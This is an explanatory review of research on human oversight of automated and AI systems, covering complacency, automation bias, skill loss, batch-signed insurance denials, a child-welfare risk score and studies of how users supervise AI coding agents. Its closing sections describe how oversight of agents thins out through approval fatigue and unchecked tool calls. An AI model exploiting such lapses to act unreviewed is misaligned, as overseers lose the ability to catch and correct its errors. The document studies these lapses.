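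People can also help an AI by making different mistakes from it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions included general knowledge, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Following whichever was right on each question would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the best method tested reached 69.3%. That method relied on how confident the people and the model were, and the model was often just as confident when it was wrong.

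The people came closest to matching the model at spotting deception, and in one case did slightly better. In conversations where an AI might have a hidden aim, they tended to notice social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. The comparison was between lay people and one small model, so the result could differ with experts or a stronger model. A person's judgment is also not necessarily independent of an AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a researcher and an AI system that rely on the same literature may share its mistakes.

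Chess players have had longer than people in most fields to adjust to stronger machines. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution can change rather than disappear. Players at first supplied strategy while the computer calculated, but they can shift towards directing programs that do more and more of the analysis.

People can also contribute values, which help determine which decision is right. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a doctor should treat a patient when the odds of disease exceed the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the harm of missing a sick one. If a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%. An AI system may estimate that chance better than any radiologist, but its accuracy does not determine whether nine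 is the right number. Patients and doctors can choose the number without reading any X-rays, and their choice will affect every case the system decides.

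## Why do people stop checking systems that usually work?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists who rejected far fewer of an AI tool's findings once they were used to it, possibly because they had stopped looking closely. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the early 1990s, at first mostly with flight simulators. People who are used to a machine catch fewer of its errors for several reasons, some of which take effect within half an hour and others over months.

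### Complacency

Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Each person steered, managed the fuel and monitored an automated routine that was supposed to catch malfunctions but sometimes missed one. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for the others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

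After about 20 minutes, people with the unchanging routine had become much worse at noticing its failures, catching about 33% of them, compared with 82% in the group whose routine kept changing. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the failures, but they stopped looking for them when they had other work to do. A loan officer who reviews an AI system's drafts between phone calls is in a similar position.

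Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used automation about as reliable as real equipment and varied how much thought the monitoring took. Participants flew by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose, as people gained experience with the system, and as the displays became more demanding. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, reports that monitoring of the demanding displays kept getting worse with experience. People who said they trusted automation more also monitored it less well, though this correlation doesn't show that trust was the cause. These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to supervise a reliable AI system doing complex work, because reliability and complexity each make failures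 harder to catch.

Reliability does not have this effect in every experiment. When 96 people watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, they detected about the same share of failures on each. But they did worse when they were busier, and they overlooked the machine's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A missed event produces no alert to draw attention to the error, as a false alarm does.

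People can also miss a decline in a system with a good record. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability. Its reliability then either stayed the same or fell without warning by 5 or 10 percentage points. When the drop was small, people were less likely to report a problem if the aid had started at 90%. Yet that drop should have been easier to notice, because a fall from 90% to 85% means 50% more errors, while a fall from 75% to 70% means only 20% more. Users could miss a similar decline when a company replaces the model behind a system they trust.

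### Rare errors

People often miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have since found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

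People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Particular AI errors can be similarly rare. If 1% of the loan decisions an AI system drafts for a bank are wrong, the system may make one particular mistake, such as counting the sale of a restaurant's ovens as ordinary income, only once in several thousand drafts.

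Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses are hasty responses they will correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An undo button would help a reviewer who responds too quickly, but not one whose attention has drifted.

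Another explanation, from signal detection theory, is that people see rare targets as well as ever but demand more evidence before reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this change in the response criterion and how feedback contributes to it. A reviewer who learns the truth after each case will almost always learn that accepting the result was correct, so the feedback, though accurate, gives her little practice at recognising errors.

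### Automation bias

Automation bias is accepting a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found both kinds among novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented them. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias and complacency overlap because both depend on attention. Someone who already has an answer looks less carefully at the evidence behind it.

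In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured how much wrong advice can affect radiologists' judgments. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, and showed them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
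|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight. But the tasks were different. Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and responded with probabilities, while Dratsch's saw a single grade on a scale where neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, and agreeing was easy. The order of events may also matter. In the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and those who were right at first seldom switched to a wrong AI diagnosis. Nobody has shown that the order explains the difference, since the tasks also differed,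 but a person who has already reached a view can compare the AI's suggestion with it.

### Losing track of the situation

When a machine fails, someone has to notice and then take over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the takeover in 1995 using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working things out to passively taking in the program's conclusions. Human factors researchers call this difficulty the "out-of-the-loop performance problem".

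If the loan system goes down, an officer who has signed its drafts for months may be left with 40 half-finished applications and little idea of what is in them. Even if she read every letter before signing it, she remembers less about each case than if she had reached the conclusion herself.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a more general pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation (DOA) rises and a machine does more of a task, results improve while it works and suffer more when it fails. They compare this to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch and published in 2014. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings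 agree. Tau runs from −1, meaning that a measure always fell as automation increased, to +1, meaning that it always rose.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the more automated version began to select actions as well as analyse information. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The bank would take the same step if it moved from a system that sets out an applicant's figures to one that drafts the decision. A person who still has to choose must understand the case well enough to do so, and can use that understanding if the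 machine fails.

### How firm is the trade-off?

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to rest on only two experiments, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis, because the other four did not measure a return to manual work. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a perfect −1 could reflect a small loss or a disastrous one. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

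Professionals may behave differently in a realistic setting. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full simulator of their control room, with different degrees of automation for carrying out procedures. More automation increased the crews' situation awareness and made no detectable difference to their workload or how they handled failures.

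Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a different kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, while the system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Good assistance should help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the assistance itself is wrong. They also object that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

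The point about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study does not refute the trade-off. But that point doesn't show that the trade-off holds for experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more experiments on simple tasks will settle it, because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. A designer who lets an AI system choose actions therefore has good reason to expect that people will find it harder to take over, but has no reliable estimate of how much harder.

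### Loss of skill

An officer who has lost track of 40 applications can catch up by reading them, provided she still knows how to assess one. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why she might lose that skill. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine does it well. They also expect the operator to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill, but automation has removed the practice that maintained that skill. Bainbridge added that the people monitoring automated plants in her time had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The most successful automation might therefore need the greatest investment in training, even if a company bought it to save on staff.

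Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. A beginner who delegates a task from the start may never learn enough to supervise it. Experienced people can have the same problem just outside their expertise, as when a programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so if overseers become less careful and approve faulty work, their approvals could train later models to produce more of it.

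The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI in everyday work is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

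The study was observational, so something other than the tool may have changed between the two periods. The doctors were busier, with the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382. Even with the tool switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Since randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection, this suggests that part of the fall came from the workload or a different mix of patients.

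Even if the tool did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the tool to mark something, which might pass after a week without it. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to use the tool or not, then test them all unaided on the same recorded examinations, immediately and again some weeks later.

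### When checking less is right

Some of this decline in checking may be sensible, because time spent watching a reliable machine is time taken from other work. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, gave 65 engineering students a flight simulation with three tasks of equal importance. In four of the five groups, an alarm helped with one of the tasks, which was to spot engine faults. The alarm missed between one and five of every 16 faults, depending on the group:

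| Faults the alarm missed, out of 16 | Share of these that people caught | Faults that neither caught, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.5 |

The differences in how many of the faults missed by the alarm people caught could be due to chance. If they are real, the people with the best alarm were the least vigilant, yet fewer faults got past them and the alarm together. Eye-tracking showed that they spent less time on the engine gauges and more on steering. On average they underestimated the alarm, judging it 87% reliable when it was about 94%. A researcher who looked only at the share of the alarm's missed faults that they caught would have called them complacent. By the third ten-minute block, all four groups with an alarm caught faults about equally well, but the group with the worst alarm had to watch the gauges as much as people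 who had no alarm.

Missing rare errors can be rational too. By signal detection theory, with *p*, *L* and *k* again standing for the error rate, the loss from a missed error and the cost of a needless rejection, a reviewer should reject a result when the evidence is at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*k* / *L*)

times as likely to come from a wrong result as from a sound one. If half the results are wrong and the two mistakes cost the same, this threshold is 1. If only 1% are wrong, it is 99, so the reviewer should let a result through unless the evidence against it is very strong. For a reviewer who is fairly good at telling wrong results from sound ones (a sensitivity of 2), the best possible policy gives these detection rates:

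| Results that are wrong | Cost of a missed error, compared with a needless rejection | Errors the reviewer should catch | Sound results the reviewer should reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | The same | 10% | Almost none |
| 1% | 99 times as much | 84% | 16% |

A clerk who checks small refunds might therefore be right to let most of the rare errors through. A radiologist who had seen equally few errors would be making a serious mistake by doing the same with cancers, because the higher stakes justify more checking.

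Experience is a poor guide to how much checking a system needs. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, about 61% of reviewers will find no error in their first 100 cases, even if they check each one perfectly. They learn that checking takes time and finds nothing, but not how bad the first missed error will be.

An organisation could find out whether its reviewers are saving effort sensibly by comparing how they treat minor and serious errors. If they pass small refunds quickly but read large ones carefully, they are probably adjusting to the stakes. If their detection rate falls by the same amount for both, they have probably stopped looking. Most of the simulator experiments did not vary how serious a missed failure would be, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

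## When do officials, doctors and claims reviewers really review automated decisions?

In a real workplace, the employer decides how long a reviewer can spend on each case and which records the reviewer can open. Simulator experiments can't show whether a judge or an insurance doctor can catch errors under those conditions, though many policies on government algorithms assume they can.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines that assumption. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that cover how officials should oversee algorithms, and found three approaches:

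| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human step is enough to escape the limits |
| Human discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People tend to use this discretion badly |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

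Real review of an automated decision usually involves the authority to override the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green argues that officials already have this authority in most high-stakes settings, and that explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

Some of his evidence comes from officials at work. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrule a defendant's risk score, usually to detain someone the algorithm would release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

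As with refused loans, nobody can tell how many of these detentions were mistakes, and a judge may properly consider factors the score leaves out. The racial gap is harder to defend, although defendants with equal scores can differ in other ways.

Green also argues that promising human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court's concerns about its accuracy still apply. He adds that when something goes wrong, people blame the official who used the tool rather than the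 leaders who bought it.

He would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

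### Signing denials in batches

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states one of the insurer's doctors has to review the claim first. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

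Cigna's system, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks claims against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match, the system sends it to a doctor for denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. One doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases.

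One of the claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer read his records and ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Cost helps explain the speed. The usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which it expected would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so these denials made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on them. Cigna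 also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review comes after treatment, so nobody loses care. Patients sued in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says the doctors consider the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

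In March 2025 the judge dismissed the patients' claim to the unpaid benefits but let some of them sue Cigna for breaching its duties to them and for unfair competition. He pointed to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). According to a *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and the two sides expected to argue until March 2027 about whether those plaintiffs can represent other patients. No court has yet decided how carefully the doctors worked.

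Cigna's defence has some merit, because a doctor can quickly see that a code is missing from a list. But if the doctor checks nothing else, the signature adds almost nothing to the software's check. Whether van Terheyden needed the test depended on his medical history, which the outside reviewer read.

### Doctors who dismiss most warnings

When a hospital doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, takes another drug that interacts with it, or needs a different dose. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

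These figures could mean that doctors are careless, that they think for themselves, or that most of the alerts are bad. The software may warn about a drug combination that a patient has taken safely for years, or about an "allergy" that was only an upset stomach. If 95 of every 100 warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who judges every one correctly will override 95% of them.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues examined whether doctors were right to override automated alerts. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of recommendations based on a patient's kidney function. Reviewers judged samples of these overrides and found 92% of those for allergies appropriate, but only 12% of those for kidney function. So almost identical override rates can come from decisions of very different quality. The useless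 allergy warnings may also have led to more bad overrides by getting doctors used to dismissing alerts.

### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

Discrimination is harder to catch than a bad drug warning, because it may show only when many decisions are compared. A bank that lends to one man and refuses one woman may have good reasons for both decisions.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. They first paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. To simulate a loan, they received money, invested it at a profit and chose how much to give back.

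The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind did not use either characteristic.

Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did more sums or paid back more. Those with AI saw how it graded each characteristic, and the researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

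The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own prejudices affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

Yet the participants often went against the AI's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, reports that people followed the fair and generic systems equally little. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They didn't disagree specifically with the discriminatory part of its advice, so the AI could still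 shift their choices in one direction, and their rate of disagreement alone would be a misleading measure of vigilance. Most would also have earned significantly more by following either system.

The setup made it hard for the professionals to improve on the AI's predictions, because the researchers had given the AI only facts that they could also see. Correcting for discrimination was easier, because the screen showed a separate grade for gender. A professional could have ignored that grade and relied on the others.

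Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest one reason people might not do this at work. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI system, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right.

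Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, and nobody in the experiment had an employer to please. But the payments gave the professionals an interest similar to an employer's. A loan officer whose bank rewards only repayment has little reason to question advice that seems to predict repayment, even if the advice is based partly on gender.

### A faulty score at a child welfare hotline

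A technical fault in Pennsylvania provides better evidence that officials can correct an algorithm. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave workers a tool that uses a family's public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

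For some time, the tool wrongly read parts of some families' histories as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done:

| Cases | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, and too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, and correct or too high | About 30% |
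| All cases marked as needing approval to drop | 66% |
| Cases marked this way by mistake | 57% |

If the workers had followed the screen, the first two figures would be about the same. Families whose true scores should have triggered the approval rule were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low.

The workers did take the tool into account. Once they had it, they investigated 71% of these highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

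Later visits suggest that they were right not to follow the low scores. When social workers visited families with scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15% of the rest. This is good evidence, though it depends on another official's judgement and covers only the families that someone investigated.

The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They may have feared missing an abused child more than ordering an unnecessary visit. They also don't seem to have discovered that the tool was broken. Many probably formed an opinion from the call and the records and then gave the score only some weight, which still protected families.

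### What the call workers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. The workers heard the call and could open the same records the tool drew on, which still showed the family's real history where the tool had read a zero. They had time to look, and they knew how to interpret the records because they had done the job before the tool existed. They could also disagree with the score, usually without asking anyone.

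The study can't show which of these mattered most, because all of them were present at once. A comparison with the other settings gives some clues:

| Reviewers | Evidence beyond the system's own | Power to disagree | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | None or little | Yes, according to Cigna | Denials within seconds, according to ProPublica |
| Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment | None | Yes | Frequent disagreement, but the bias remained |
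| Judges with risk scores | The hearing and the case file | Yes | Frequent disagreement, often harsher on Black defendants |
| Hotline workers | The call and the family's records | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | More disagreement where the score was wrong |

In all four settings people could, at least officially, reject the system's answer, so this power alone can't explain the difference. Separate evidence seems more important, but the judges had plenty of it. They may have suffered from one-sided feedback, since a judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but never learns which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble.

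If Bainbridge is right about lost practice, workers hired after the tool arrived may do less well. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave this question open.

Green mentions the Allegheny workers as an exception to the general pattern. Their case supports his demand for evidence, because nobody could have inferred their success from the county's policy. But it also shows that the evidence he proposes to require is hard to get in advance. The county got its best evidence about its oversight by accident, after more than a year's worth of decisions made with the tool. To get such evidence beforehand, an agency would have to run a trial in which some scores are wrong, and because children's welfare is at stake, it could ethically do so only on past or invented cases.

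### Telling a review from a signature

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short shows that no review took place, but a longer time doesn't prove that one did, because a reviewer may leave a file open while answering email. A more useful sign is whether the reviewer takes longer over thick files than thin ones, as someone who is really reading usually will.

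The time reviewers get for each decision also indicates how much review their employer allows. In 2024, ProPublica reported on Cigna's targets for decisions that doctors made one at a time, in a story republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. The doctors had about four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Some told a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

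An organisation can also check what evidence reviewers use. Its logs may show whether they opened the original records or only the system's summary. Their written reasons may include information the system didn't have, such as what a caller told a hotline worker. If the reasons only ever repeat the system's output, the reviewers have probably added nothing.

Overrides are the most tempting measure and the easiest to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Three offices might review them like this:

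| | Overrides | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Office A | 100 | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| Office B | 100 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Office C | 30 | 28 | 2 | 24 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, although A overrides at random and B catches 90% of the errors. Only C, which overrides least, leaves people better off than no review would. Green found official guidance that treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Under such a rule, C would attract more suspicion than A, and its staff might start rejecting sound decisions to look independent.

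Comparing how often reviewers override wrong decisions with how often they override right ones reveals more about their judgement than their overall override rate does. In Allegheny County, workers dropped 34% of all the cases marked as needing approval but 43% of those the tool had marked by mistake, which suggests that they could distinguish mistakes from correct decisions to some extent.

This comparison requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide if few people make them. If 5% of patients who are denied coverage appeal and the insurer reverses half of those denials, the other 95% of denials could include many mistakes or hardly any. The insurer would learn more by having outside doctors read the full files for a random sample of all its denials.

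In some work, even outside experts may have no agreed answer against which to check a reviewer's decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where an AI system's developer and the employer using it may have different ideas of fairness. If they disagree about whom the employer should have hired, it is hard to prove that a reviewer who accepted the system's choice was merely deferring to it. The article concludes that, for now, the only workable way to prove this in court is to call an expert witness.

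## How well do people oversee AI agents on long tasks?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow a chain of actions, each of which can affect the next, whereas Cigna's doctors and the hotline workers in Allegheny County reviewed one decision at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, each user instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The user can approve these actions one by one, watch them as they happen, or look only at the result.

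### Less human involvement in harder tasks

People take part in a smaller share of an agent's actions when the task is complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending an email) by agents that customers had built on the company's models. A Claude model read each call in context, rated the task's complexity and judged whether a person was involved. By its ratings, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run).

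The share of calls with no human involvement rises from 13% on simple tasks to 33% on complex ones. Complex tasks also take more calls, so the number of these calls grows much faster than their share. At these rates, a ten-call edit would include about one of them, and a 400-call project would include about 130.

Anthropic offers two explanations for why people oversee agents less on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. If experience explains most of the gap, the gap is less worrying, because the people giving agents more freedom are the ones who know them best. Anthropic can't tell whether it does, because it doesn't know how long the people behind these calls have been using agents.

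The percentages are rough. The researchers checked the model's labels by hand and found that labels of "no human involvement" were nearly always right, but labels of "human involvement" were sometimes wrong. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper limits, although some customers may also review the work later, where the company can't see it. The figures count a person who clicks "allow" without reading as involved. The data cover a single provider in late 2025 and early 2026.

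### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic can follow the users of its own coding agent from one session to the next. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

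Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action beforehand has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Users thus move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Many interruptions look like supervision. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

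But experienced users may interrupt more often because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study didn't count the errors that nobody stopped, so the rising interruption rate doesn't show that these users catch a larger share of them. Claude Code also asked for approvals by default at the time, so some users may simply have found the setting that turns the requests off. Watching gets harder as turns get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

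Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than people's interruptions as tasks got harder. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. These questions may make up for some of the lost human involvement, but the agent won't ask about a wrong assumption it treats as settled. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

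Developers describe a similar mix of methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. Seventy per cent pay closer attention when the work is important or risky, and some interviewees said they review complex tasks more carefully. This can be consistent with Anthropic's figures, since a person can approve fewer steps and still read the result with more care. A deadline can override these intentions. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they decided to test whether it worked without reading any of it.

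### Approval fatigue

A programmer who has to approve every action an AI agent takes may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. It resembles the complacency that psychologists found in people using flight simulators, except that the agent stops and asks for approval each time.

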